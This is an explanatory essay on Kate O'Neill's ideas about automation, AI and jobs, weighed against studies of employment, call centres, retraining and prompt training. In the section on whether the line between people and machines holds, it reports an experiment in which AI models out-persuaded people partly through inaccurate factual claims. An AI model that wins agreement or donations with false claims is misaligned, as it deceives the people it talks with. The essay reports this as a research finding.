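# Kate O'Neill on automation, AI and the future of human work

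## O'Neill's work and what she expects to happen to jobs

Kate O'Neill is an American author, speaker and consultant who advises business leaders on technology and goes by the name "Tech Humanist". She was one of the first 100 employees at Netflix and its first content manager, when the company still rented out DVDs. In Digital HR Leaders' *A Smarter Framework for Human Centered Decisions in HR*, a 2026 podcast interview, she recalls running the film database there and learning to think of its completeness as something customers would feel when they looked for a film. She later founded KO Insights, an advisory firm. According to KO Insights' *Event Planner Resources*, she has worked with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the United Nations. Her business is keynote talks and consulting, and she tells employers that every AI project needs a great deal of tailoring, which is a service she sells.

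Three of O'Neill's books bear on work. According to her firm's guides to the first two, *Tech Humanist* (2018) argues for using a company's purpose as its technology strategy, and *A Future So Bright* (2021) adds "strategic optimism", which means planning for the best outcome while working to prevent the worst. *What Matters Next* (2025) adds tools for making decisions under uncertainty. One is the Now-Next Continuum, a timeline on which leaders compare the future they think most likely with the one they would prefer and look for decisions that would narrow the gap.

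### Tech humanism, meaning and purpose

Tech humanism is O'Neill's view that a company should align its business goals with human goals as closely as it can. Her reason is that technology amplifies the values of the organisation that uses it, so she wants companies to make sure that "as automated experiences scale, they scale human values with them".

O'Neill uses "meaning" to refer to what matters to a person and why, including identity, accomplishment and the sense of contributing to something larger. She describes purpose as "the shape that meaning takes in business" and asks leaders to write down, in three to five words, what their organisation is trying to do.

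She thinks such a statement helps both people and machines. People work well when they feel connected to something meaningful, and they can rally around a few plain words. Machines work well when given clear, succinct instructions towards an outcome, and the purpose statement is shorthand for that outcome. The argument about people is stronger. In the same interview, O'Neill explains that a good prompt, the written instruction a person gives an AI system, should spell out what success looks like and what to leave out, and a five-word statement cannot do that. A purpose statement might help a manager decide which AI projects are worth having, but somebody still has to write the detailed instructions.

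### Tasks, jobs and work

O'Neill compares "the future of work" to a Russian nesting doll, because people use the phrase for several topics at once. A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Workflow is the route that tasks take from one person to the next. The workplace is where the work is done. Work as a whole includes all of these, plus labour relations and whatever people get from working besides pay.

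One of O'Neill's examples shows why the levels matter. Barry used to submit approvals to Sally, who sent them on to Tom. After automation, they go directly to Tom. The company has automated a task and shortened a workflow, and Sally is wondering whether she still has a job. That depends on what else she does and on what her employer decides to do with her time.

O'Neill advises anyone reading about AI and jobs to ask "which part of AI, which part of the future of work", and exactly what someone has measured. This is good advice. Suppose a study finds that AI can do half the tasks in an occupation. To conclude that half the jobs will disappear, one has to make assumptions about how employers will regroup the remaining tasks and how much more customers will buy if the product gets cheaper.

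She applies the same reasoning to productivity, which she calls "a metric we should be using to measure systems and tools, not people". She blames the habit of measuring people this way on Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of breaking work into timed steps. She would rather assess people by their effectiveness, communication, useful output and outcomes.

This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because "useful output" is already close to what economists mean by productivity, and some of the best evidence about AI tools comes from measuring the people who use them. In one call-centre study, an AI assistant raised overall productivity by 15 per cent and helped novices most, while the most skilled agents became no more productive and the quality of their responses fell slightly. Researchers could learn this only by counting the issues agents resolved per hour. O'Neill's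 objection makes more sense as a warning against ranking employees by such a count than as a rule against collecting it.

### Her forecasts, from 2018 to 2026

The earliest forecast is also the most drastic. In *The Future of Work*, O'Neill's firm, KO Insights, advertises a keynote talk with the warning that "as many as half of all job categories risk displacement", depending on which forecast one consults. The advertisement is undated, but it mentions O'Neill's book *Tech Humanist*, which suggests 2018 or later. It cites no study. The best-known estimate of about that size comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who calculated in 2013 that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation. If that is the source, the advertisement has turned a share of workers into a share of job categories, each of which can hold a few thousand workers or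 a few million. Frey and Osborne were also estimating what machines might become able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. KO Insights also asks what displacement would do to people's sense of accomplishment. O'Neill returns to this concern in Universal Basic Meaning, her proposal that everyone needs dependable sources of meaning with or without paid work.

By May 2022 she was more reassuring. In The Tech Humanist Show's *Does the Future of Work Mean More Agency for Workers?* (2022), an episode of her own podcast, she said people had "always found jobs to replace the ones that went out of fashion". Her example was the horse-and-buggy business, whose workers found something else to do after the car ruined it. She added that nobody should be glib about the help individual workers will need in changing careers. The caveat matters because total employment can recover even if the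 people who lost the old jobs never get the new ones.

In 2025 she turned to agentic AI, which takes a series of actions towards a goal rather than only producing text or images on request. In KO Insights' *Agentic AI*, she describes a "stark bifurcation" between workers whose work AI enhances and workers whose work companies have marked for elimination. Her example is the cosmetics retailer Sephora. A virtual try-on tool helps beauty advisers in its shops give more personal consultations, while in warehouses and call centres, she writes, similar systems are eliminating jobs outright. She gives no figures for the losses. The same essay describes human and artificial intelligence as "complementary, not competitive", which seems at odds with the job losses it describes.

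In the 2026 interview she concedes more, saying that AI does bring efficiencies and that with them "not every job opening remains necessary". She says new jobs will appear, but they won't necessarily replace the old ones one for one and may require different skills.

Over these years O'Neill shifted her focus from a single large number to who gains and who loses, and she stopped treating history as a sufficient answer. Her underlying optimism didn't change. She still expects AI to create new opportunities, and she was already worried about individual workers in 2022. Her forecasts are also hard to prove wrong, because only the first of these four includes a number and none has a deadline, though she has separately predicted failed mass replacements by 2030.

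### What has happened to employment so far

Nowhere near half of jobs have disappeared. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In comparison, US employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026 alone, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

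The Goldman figure covers only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it excludes hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model meant to capture the net effect, Goldman estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month.

Low job losses today are weak evidence about the eventual total, because only a quarter of US workplaces use AI so far. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman's current forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers. He also reports a finding by Goldman economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. One in 11 is a large number of people, but it is less than a fifth of what "as many as half" would suggest if all job categories were the same size.

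The most detailed evidence on who is affected comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could plausibly help with or take over, then compared employment across the groups.

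Overall, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed group it rose about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now at 89 per cent of its starting level. That is 19 per cent below the 110 per cent it would have reached had it kept pace with the least exposed. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

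How much of this is due to AI is disputed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal point out that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. They add that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, which looks more like a generally weaker labour market than an effect of AI.

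Interest rates cannot fully explain the gap for young workers, however, because it kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. AI most likely had little to do with the first drop but played a growing part in what followed. The SIEPR review also finds an AI effect more plausible from 2024 onwards, when the models were better and more firms used them.

If that is right, O'Neill was correct in 2025 that AI divides workers, but she misidentified the groups. Her Sephora example separates staff who meet customers from staff behind the scenes. The payroll data instead show a split between beginners and experienced workers, and between occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks and those where they use it to support their own work. Young workers have lost ground even in customer service, one of the exposed occupations. This is mainly because firms have hired fewer young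 people, with little sign of a rise in departures, which fits O'Neill's 2026 remark about job openings better than her earlier picture of jobs eliminated outright.

Her concession about replacement jobs also holds up well. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, which is more than the 208,000 layoffs. But the bank sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs, and a laid-off graphic designer would need retraining to work as an electrician. The construction work also ends when the building is finished. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people who lose their jobs to AI take about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest. Young people also struggle to get a first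 job in an exposed occupation.

### Why companies say they are cutting jobs

O'Neill points out that companies explain similar layoffs differently. She says Amazon attributes its cuts to hiring too many people during the pandemic, while Google and others acknowledge that efficiencies from AI contributed to theirs. She calls Amazon's account a story the company is telling, but she does not accuse anyone of lying and thinks the layoffs can have several causes at once.

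The monthly figures give good reason to be wary of the reasons employers state for job cuts. In May 2026 employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts, about 40 per cent of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265. In November they blamed it for 28 per cent of 75,321 cuts, or roughly 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI's abilities did not fall over the summer and recover in the autumn, but a monthly count can swing because of a few large announcements or because companies find it convenient to give different reasons.

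Companies can have other motives for cutting jobs. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal find that some seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment or to undo pandemic hiring. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, made a similar point in April, saying that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, the money for them is going to AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma describes firms that are cutting jobs even though most executives report no productivity gain. Such a company may be betting on future savings, or it may be blaming AI for the cuts because that is more flattering than admitting to weak sales.

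The AI explanation may still be true in some cases. Challenger noted that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, which tied it to long-term plans for how the work gets done. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Human resources executives say that AI shows up more in merged roles and in people they never hire, and those never appear in a layoff announcement. An employer who reads that a competitor has cut thousands of jobs "because of AI" therefore learns very little about which tasks, if any, the competitor has automated.

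## Choosing which work to automate

O'Neill has never set out her advice on what to automate as a single procedure. She gives it piecemeal, in talks, essays and interviews from 2019 to 2026. Arranged in the order an employer would need it, which is not an order she gives, it comes to four steps:

1. Split the job into tasks.
2. Give prediction to machines and sense-making to people.
3. Ask three questions about what the change will do to people.
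4. Keep a person reviewing any decision that affects someone's life.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

In Cottle's *Why AI and ESG Must Evolve Together* (2025), a podcast interview, O'Neill suggests building jobs up from tasks. Employers would group the tasks that suit people separately from those that suit machines, and the resulting roles will differ from today's. An employer who starts by asking which existing jobs a machine could fill will miss this change in roles.

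O'Neill sorts tasks by separating sense-making from prediction. People take in the world through their senses and use context, judgement and lived experience to work out what matters. Machines start from data and use statistical models to predict things such as the next word in a sentence or a product to recommend.

One of O'Neill's favourite examples is a doctor who hears "I'm fine" from a teenager and then from an elderly patient. The words can mean very different things, and she thinks a language model may miss the difference unless someone has programmed it to notice. She still wants machines in the consulting room, where a listening system can transcribe the appointment. The doctor can later search the transcript for something the patient mentioned in passing, such as a cold, that may explain the illness.

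Her business example is Walmart's inventory system, which she describes in her KO Insights essay on agentic AI. The software predicts demand from sales history, weather forecasts and local events. An augmented-reality display shows shop staff which items need attention, and the staff decide what to do. O'Neill writes that the system has reduced shortages and overstocking and freed staff from tedious scanning. She gives no figures and doesn't mention whether Walmart now schedules fewer staff hours.

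### Three questions about agentic AI

In the same essay, O'Neill gives leaders three questions to ask about any agentic AI project. The first is whether the project enhances human capability or merely replaces it. She expects enhancement to create more lasting value, though she told Cottle that replacing some kinds of human labour will sometimes be right.

But one system often does both. The Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, an analysis of millions of job postings, found AI automating and augmenting work within the same roles at the same time. Cottle told O'Neill that his own company had added AI to its contact centre to improve the service and had not cut staff, but would now hire fewer people as it grew. She called this a sound approach. It is kinder to the existing staff, but the people the company never hires lose out, and they are probably the same young applicants whose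 prospects have worsened, according to the payroll data. An employer could honestly answer "enhance" and still hire fewer beginners.

Her second question is about effects beyond the visible roles, as in her Sephora example, where the job losses are behind the scenes. She warns that an attractive customer interface may hide warehouse automation that devastates the towns where a company operates.

Automation can also affect customers. O'Neill's example in her 2019 talk *The Design of Meaning for the Future of Humanity* is Amazon Go, a shop without cashiers where sensors charge customers for whatever they pick up. The app told customers not to take anything off the shelf for anyone else, because they would pay for it. O'Neill wondered whether people who shopped this way would get used to not helping a stranger reach the top shelf. She admitted that the example was a stretch, but someone looking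 only at the cashiers' jobs would miss this possible effect.

The third question is whether the company is investing as heavily in human potential as in technology. O'Neill doesn't explain how to compare the two. If she means equal spending, a company that found a cheaper AI system would need to spend less on training its staff, which makes little sense. A better question is what the staff need to do the changed job well and whether the budget covers it.

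### Keeping people in the decision

O'Neill does not object to automating small decisions that have little effect on anyone's life. In the Digital HR Leaders interview, she says that for business strategy and choices that affect people, she wants AI to make a recommendation, show its reasoning and leave a person to check it. Suppose software ranks employees by performance and the top-ranked employee is unsuited to managing people. A human resources manager who knows that employee can see that a high performance ranking doesn't make them the right person to promote.

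For agentic systems, she adds that a company should decide in advance which actions the system may take, when it needs human review, how to notice if its behaviour drifts, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Such rules are more useful than a general promise to keep a "human in the loop" because someone can write them down and check them later. But review only protects people if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree. A manager who must approve 300 recommendations in a morning doesn't have that time, and mostly takes the blame when something goes wrong.

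### Replacing a call centre

Call centres are O'Neill's standard example of automation done badly. In the 2026 interview she criticises the idea of applying AI across the whole company and cutting 15,000 support staff. She told Cottle that a company comparing wages with the price of conversational AI leaves out several consequences. The town loses jobs, as steel towns did when the mill closed. The company loses knowledge, morale and teams that can handle unexpected events. Running the AI also harms the environment.

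The environmental argument is the weakest of these. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. At that rate, a twenty-message chat would use about 5 watt-hours, roughly what an office computer uses in five minutes. Voice systems may need more, but electricity use seems unlikely to be the deciding factor.

Losing local jobs is a serious harm, but most of it falls on the town, so a company could measure it perfectly and still have no financial reason to care. Losing knowledge and morale hurts the company itself, so O'Neill can appeal to its self-interest. In *Navigating AI's Impact on Leadership and Human-Centric Innovation*, a February 2025 interview with What's the BUZZ?, she makes the same case about retaining staff and keeping customers' trust, which companies tend to notice only after an efficiency drive has damaged them.

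*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best evidence for keeping the staff and giving them AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents could ignore them. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, according to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026).

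Several other results also fit O'Neill's argument. Agents seem to have learned from the assistant, because they still did better when it was out of service. Customers were politer and asked for a manager less often. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which the average agent had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the assistant to learn from. The researchers think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. If so, a company that dismisses its best agents loses the people whose methods the next version would copy, and O'Neill is right to count the loss of knowledge as a disadvantage.

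But the study only compared agents who had AI with agents who didn't, so it cannot show that augmentation works better than replacing agents with AI. The assistant was also built on GPT-3, and today's systems can handle far more of a conversation by themselves. Augmentation can shrink a workforce too. If each agent resolves 15 per cent more issues and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 13 per cent fewer agents.

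The gains also don't appear everywhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but didn't resolve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. The top performers in both companies had the least to gain, so an employer might reasonably let them switch the tool off.

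### Her prediction of failed replacements

O'Neill told Cottle in September 2025 that by 2030 at least a few big companies would probably replace large numbers of people with AI and then have to undo it. She also expected some industries to go ahead with replacement before they were ready, leaving many people looking for other work.

Small examples already existed when she made the prediction. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting human agents again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August, after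 the finance workers' union objected, and conceded that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant.

Neither case is quite what O'Neill predicted. Forty-five jobs is a small number for a bank with tens of thousands of employees, and Klarna kept its AI assistant and added people alongside it. But both cases show that a company can misjudge how much of a service job its software has taken over, and may find out only when customers or staff complain. With four years left, her prediction seems more likely than not to come true, partly because it requires only "a few" reversals among all the world's large companies.

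Some broader evidence supports her view. Product Impact Pod reports that a May 2026 Gartner study of 350 companies with more than $1 billion in revenue found that AI-driven layoffs consistently produced worse results than using AI to augment staff. The layoffs may not have caused all of the difference, since companies in trouble are more likely to cut jobs. Still, the study gives boards little reason to expect that cutting staff will be the quickest way to get a return on AI.

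### "Automate the meaningful too"

O'Neill thinks it makes sense to automate tedious tasks, but she thinks it would be a mistake to stop there, and says to "automate the meaningful too". In KO Insights' *Universal Basic Meaning*, she points out that companies often pick tasks for automation because they are mundane and repetitive. Everyone else then experiences the automated tasks as checkouts, phone menus and online forms. If companies automate only what they regard as meaningless, people will spend more and more of their lives dealing with meaningless systems.

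O'Neill's argument moves rather quickly from work that is dull for the worker to experiences that are meaningless for the person going through them. Closing a dead customer's account may be an agent's fortieth routine request of the day, but the widow on the phone will remember it for years. This difference makes O'Neill's advice more useful, since an employer choosing tasks to automate should ask how much a task matters to the person on the receiving end, as well as how much it bores the person doing it.

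In her 2019 talk, O'Neill says she wants designers to "automate empathy", that is, to imagine what a person in the situation is going through and build the system accordingly. Her model is Disney's theme parks. She sums up their purpose as "create magical experiences", and she thinks this justified spending $1 billion on wristbands that work as ticket, room key and wallet and let staff greet visitors by name. Checking tickets is dull work, but Disney automated it with the visitor's feelings in mind.

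In the same talk, however, she insists that people cannot let machines determine what is meaningful. The two claims are consistent if people decide what matters and design it into the system, which then delivers it to millions of customers. In her later keynote *Tech Humanism*, O'Neill says that automation amplifies whatever it is applied to, whether meaning or absurdity, so someone has to make the choice before the system goes live.

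This works well for a wristband, because Disney's designers could plan nearly everything it does, but less well for a chatbot that writes its own replies. No designer has chosen what the chatbot will tell the widow, so it has to work out during the conversation whether she needs the form, sympathy or a person. A company can set limits, test replies and decide which calls should always go to a human, but it can't settle in advance what will matter in every conversation. Agentic systems will face such choices more often.

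### Whether the line between people and machines holds

O'Neill has always accepted that the division of strengths between people and technology would change. In KO Insights' *10 Fundamental Insights about the Tech-Driven Future for Humanity*, she lists managing people, making judgement calls, building relationships and noticing nuance as things technology does poorly, and adds "(Yet.)". In 2019 she showed her audience photographs of puppies that image-recognition software confused with muffins, but in the later keynote she acknowledged that developers had mostly solved the problem.

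Persuasion is a harder test because it seems to require reading another person and adjusting to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI competed with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI changed minds more than any of these groups. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a typed conversation. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

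The way the AI won is more favourable to O'Neill. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the AI seems to have won through volume, which is widely seen as a machine strength, and it may not have understood people any better than the debaters did. Months later, only a small part of its influence on opinions remained, and its effect on donations was undetectable.

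An employer choosing a fundraiser would still notice that the AI raised three times as much. O'Neill's distinction describes how people and machines approach a task, but it is a poor guide to who will do it better. A predictive system can produce a reply that customers experience as empathy, whatever is happening inside it. The experiments don't undermine the example of the doctor who hears "I'm fine", because they used only text and nobody could hear a tone of voice. But some AI models already process speech directly, and it would be risky to build a career on the assumption that they will never learn to hear when a patient doesn't mean it.

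Employers would do better to test each task and repeat the test when the models improve. They should also choose the measure carefully. Measuring donations per conversation would not have revealed the false claims, and a charity could lose its reputation over them.

O'Neill's rule about meaning needs a different defence from the one she usually gives. In 2019 she said that determining meaning was not machines' "strong suit", and in a 2025 talk described in KO Insights' *Why We Can't Leave Meaning Up to Machines* she argued that AI has learned from people's words but lacks their lived experience. Andrew Keen, in *What Makes Us Human?*, his introduction to a 2026 interview with her, replies that bots are fast becoming better than people at extracting meaning from the world. If the rule depended on machines being bad at this, it would no longer apply once they became good at it. But a hospital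 with software that could perfectly predict a patient's choice should still ask the patient, because it is the patient's life, and that reason for leaving people in charge remains just as strong as the models improve.

### The work that remains

O'Neill hopes that dividing tasks well will leave people with better jobs. In *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, by contrast, the philosopher John Danaher expects technology to take over the parts of people's jobs that gave them purpose and satisfaction, though he thinks it is unlikely to put most people out of work.

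In Allen's *The real risk of AI*, the Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor describes Petr, a subtitle translator who works on television programmes and video games, from English into Czech. He enjoys working out how to make a joke funny in another language, or when two characters would switch from the formal to the informal "you". Agencies now run the script through AI and ask translators to tidy up the result, at twice the pace and for half the price. Translators told O'Connor that it is hard to think of a fresh solution after seeing the machine's version. She also cites a Swedish study of one programme, which found that its subtitles got worse on every measure after the change.

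This is awkward for O'Neill because the job and the subtitles are both worse, yet the agencies could claim to have followed most of her advice. They split the job into tasks, gave prediction to the machine and judgement to the translator, and kept a person to review the output. They could even say that the tool enhances translators, who now get through twice as much.

The support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study also worked with machine suggestions, and their work seems to have become more pleasant. But they could ignore the suggestions, and they weren't paid half as much for each chat. O'Connor noticed a similar difference across the workplaces she visited. People were unhappy when they had to fill the gaps in a machine's work, as in Amazon warehouses where robots set the pace. They were happier when they felt the machine was working for them. Swedish miners who supervise self-driving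 trucks from a control room, for example, talked about sending the trucks where they wanted.

In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that this work can be meaningful and well paid. He makes an exception for mediocre AI. Translation may be an example, because the software is good enough for agencies to cut the rate they pay, but Petr still has to correct its output.

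In her essay on agentic AI, O'Neill calls power the core ethical issue and asks who controls these systems, but her three questions for leaders don't include whether the people doing the work had any say. An employer could easily add that question. In Sweden, employers must negotiate with workers before introducing technology that changes a job. The miners used those talks to discuss where the control room would go and what it would mean for everyone in the mine to be visible at all times, and they reached a series of compromises with the company.

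## Preparing workers for AI

### Telling staff what the AI is for

O'Neill wants leaders to tell staff why they are introducing an AI system and what they hope to achieve with it. If they don't intend it to replace anyone, she told Digital HR Leaders, they should say so, because employees will otherwise assume the worst. Managers who see their company as a kind employer tend to think nobody there would suspect it of planning to replace people, while their staff sit "nervously chewing their nails" and wait for an announcement. In Fortune's *AI won't decide the future, leaders will* (2026), McKinsey's Carolyn Dewar describes leaders who ask for bold experiments with AI while launching efficiency programmes that employees take as a sign of coming job cuts.

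Employees may overestimate the immediate danger of losing their jobs to AI. HR Dive reports that in a New York Fed survey published in September 2025, firms adopting AI were more likely to retrain workers than to replace them, and very few had laid anyone off because of it. But some had reduced hiring. An employer that promises no layoffs but plans to leave vacancies unfilled should tell staff about both.

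O'Neill's advice is easiest to follow when the news is good. She says less about what to tell workers when the company expects to cut jobs or hasn't decided. The company could still say which teams it is reviewing, when it will decide and what help it will offer. Some good people will leave after hearing this, which is presumably one reason companies keep quiet. But silence also does harm. In AI-Curious' *How to Make Human-First Tech Decisions*, O'Neill discusses why reskilling fails when people don't believe they have a future at the company.

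O'Neill gives the example of Sally, whose approval step disappeared when Barry's requests began going straight to Tom. Sally has lost a regular reason to talk to two colleagues, and perhaps the part of her day that made her feel needed. O'Neill uses her case to argue that "digital transformation" includes changes in behaviour and emotion as well as in workflow.

The company may also have lost something. O'Neill finds in her workshops that departments often use words such as "batch" or "order" differently. If Barry's and Tom's departments did, Sally may have been correcting for the difference without anyone noticing. On the podcast HR, We Have a Problem, O'Neill argued that employees who resist a new technology may have noticed a real loss, such as the loss of institutional knowledge, that the organisation hasn't acknowledged. Sally's manager should find out what she does with the approvals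 before removing her step, and tell her what she will be doing instead.

### Prompt skilling

O'Neill starts with "minimum viable skilling", the least training that every organisation should provide. She means prompt skilling, or teaching every employee to write clear instructions for AI systems. Employees would say what a good result looks like and what to leave out, and might also specify a format, such as a list of five options, or ask the system to act in a particular role.

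O'Neill recommends a training programme partly because many companies have bought AI tools that their staff don't use. Employees tell her they tried one, disliked the result and decided it was a waste of time. She thinks they have a point, since first attempts are often poor. Training would also bring AI use into the open, so that the company can agree when it is appropriate, how people should disclose it and who checks for invented facts before a report reaches a customer.

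The following pair of prompts is an illustration, not one of O'Neill's own. A warehouse manager might begin with:

> Write an email about the new rota.

A better version would be:

> Write an email to the 14 warehouse staff saying that the new rota starts on 1 March. Keep it under 150 words. Make clear that nobody's total hours will change, and ask anyone who can't work a new shift to speak to Priya by Friday. Don't explain the reasons, because I'll do that in person on Thursday.

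A new assistant would have needed most of the same information. This is why O'Neill thinks prompting also teaches delegation and suggests it for high performers who aren't yet suited to management. It probably helps them give clearer instructions. But a manager also has to judge who can handle a task, notice when someone is struggling and tell them their work isn't good enough. Prompting a chatbot gives little practice at any of this, because a chatbot has no career to develop and won't resent being asked to start again.

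Prompt skilling is much narrower than upskilling, which improves how people do their present job, or reskilling, which prepares them for a different one. O'Neill wants all three. In Career Sessions, Career Lessons' *The Interconnected Future Of Technology And Humanity*, she said that states and cities ran some of the most effective programmes, and gave Nevada and Nebraska as examples. Someone could go to a public library, sign in to a state database of available jobs and take online courses to prepare for them. By 2026 she was also praising regional partnerships between governments and businesses. She gives no results for any of these programmes. She reassures workers that becoming familiar with technology doesn't mean becoming a programmer.

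### The worker's objection and the 28 per cent premium

O'Neill thinks some employees avoid company AI programmes because they feel they are "training their successor". She sympathises, but says AI skills are marketable, so employees who learn them will be better placed to find another job if the company does cut theirs.

Her reply doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. In the call-centre study, the assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to the other agents, so some workers are helping to build a system that could make them less necessary. An employer could answer the objection more directly by telling employees whether it will use their work to train the system and what they will get in return.

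O'Neill cites a "28% markup" when employers ask for AI skills in job listings to show that the skill is marketable. She doesn't name a source, but the figure matches one in *Beyond The Buzz* (2025), a report from Lightcast, which sells labour-market data. Lightcast found that US job postings mentioning at least one AI skill advertised salaries 28 per cent higher than postings mentioning none, or about $18,000 more a year.

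Lightcast's list contains more than 300 AI skills, including machine learning, robotics, autonomous driving and prompt engineering. An engineer who builds neural networks therefore counts in the same group as a marketing assistant who uses ChatGPT. Among the AI postings in information technology, 71 per cent listed machine learning, which a short prompting course does not teach, and only 16 per cent listed generative AI.

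Lightcast also found a premium within fields outside technology, with the largest in customer support, sales and manufacturing, so high pay in technology jobs can't be the only cause. But employers may mention AI more often in advertisements for senior or specialised roles, which would pay more anyway. Advertised pay may also differ from what the successful applicant receives. To find out what a course is worth, researchers would need to offer it to a random half of a group of similar workers and compare the two halves' pay a year or two later. Lightcast nevertheless describes the premium as "immediate, quantifiable ROI" for training.

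O'Neill also warns that people who skip the training may find every job listing asking for AI skills. That was a long way off in 2024, when AI skills appeared in 14 per cent of information technology postings, 1 per cent of customer support postings and 0.1 per cent of hospitality postings. The shares have probably risen since. But if everyone learns to prompt, as she recommends, employers will have no reason to pay extra for it. Prompting would become more like using email, which hardly anyone gets a raise for, though applicants who can't do it may miss out on an office job. Avoiding that is still a decent reason to take a short course, particularly if the employer pays for it.

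### Whether training works

Slater (2026) writes in *AI skills at work*, a blog post for the British government body Skills England, that buying AI tools is not enough because staff with access to them often lack the skill or judgement to use them well. In many organisations, staff learn by trial and error.

Two randomised experiments give some idea of what workers need to learn. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants comparable to early-career office workers teach themselves a technical subject, either with a language model or with traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan recommend short training in these skills, but they tested a set of conceptual maps instead, which made results more even across participants.

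In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant improved performance at every level of education and helped less educated people most. But education still affected how well people used the assistant and how well they did on a later task without it.

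Both results support teaching people to use AI, and they suggest that a course should spend at least as much time on checking answers as on writing prompts. People also need to know when not to use AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI improved consultants' work on tasks within its abilities but worsened it on tasks beyond them, and notes that workers struggle to tell the two kinds of task apart. O'Neill's programme includes checking for invented facts, but the name "prompt skilling" emphasises writing prompts.

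Retraining people for different work is a much bigger undertaking, and the evidence on it comes mainly from US government programmes for jobseekers. In a New York Fed paper, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied 108,215 periods of government-funded training between 2012 and 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 per cent) more per quarter than their matches.

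This is encouraging, though the trainees may have been more motivated in ways the matching couldn't account for. The gains also came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of workers. In a later version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues estimate the return for people from exposed occupations at about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. A weaker labour market could lower that return again.

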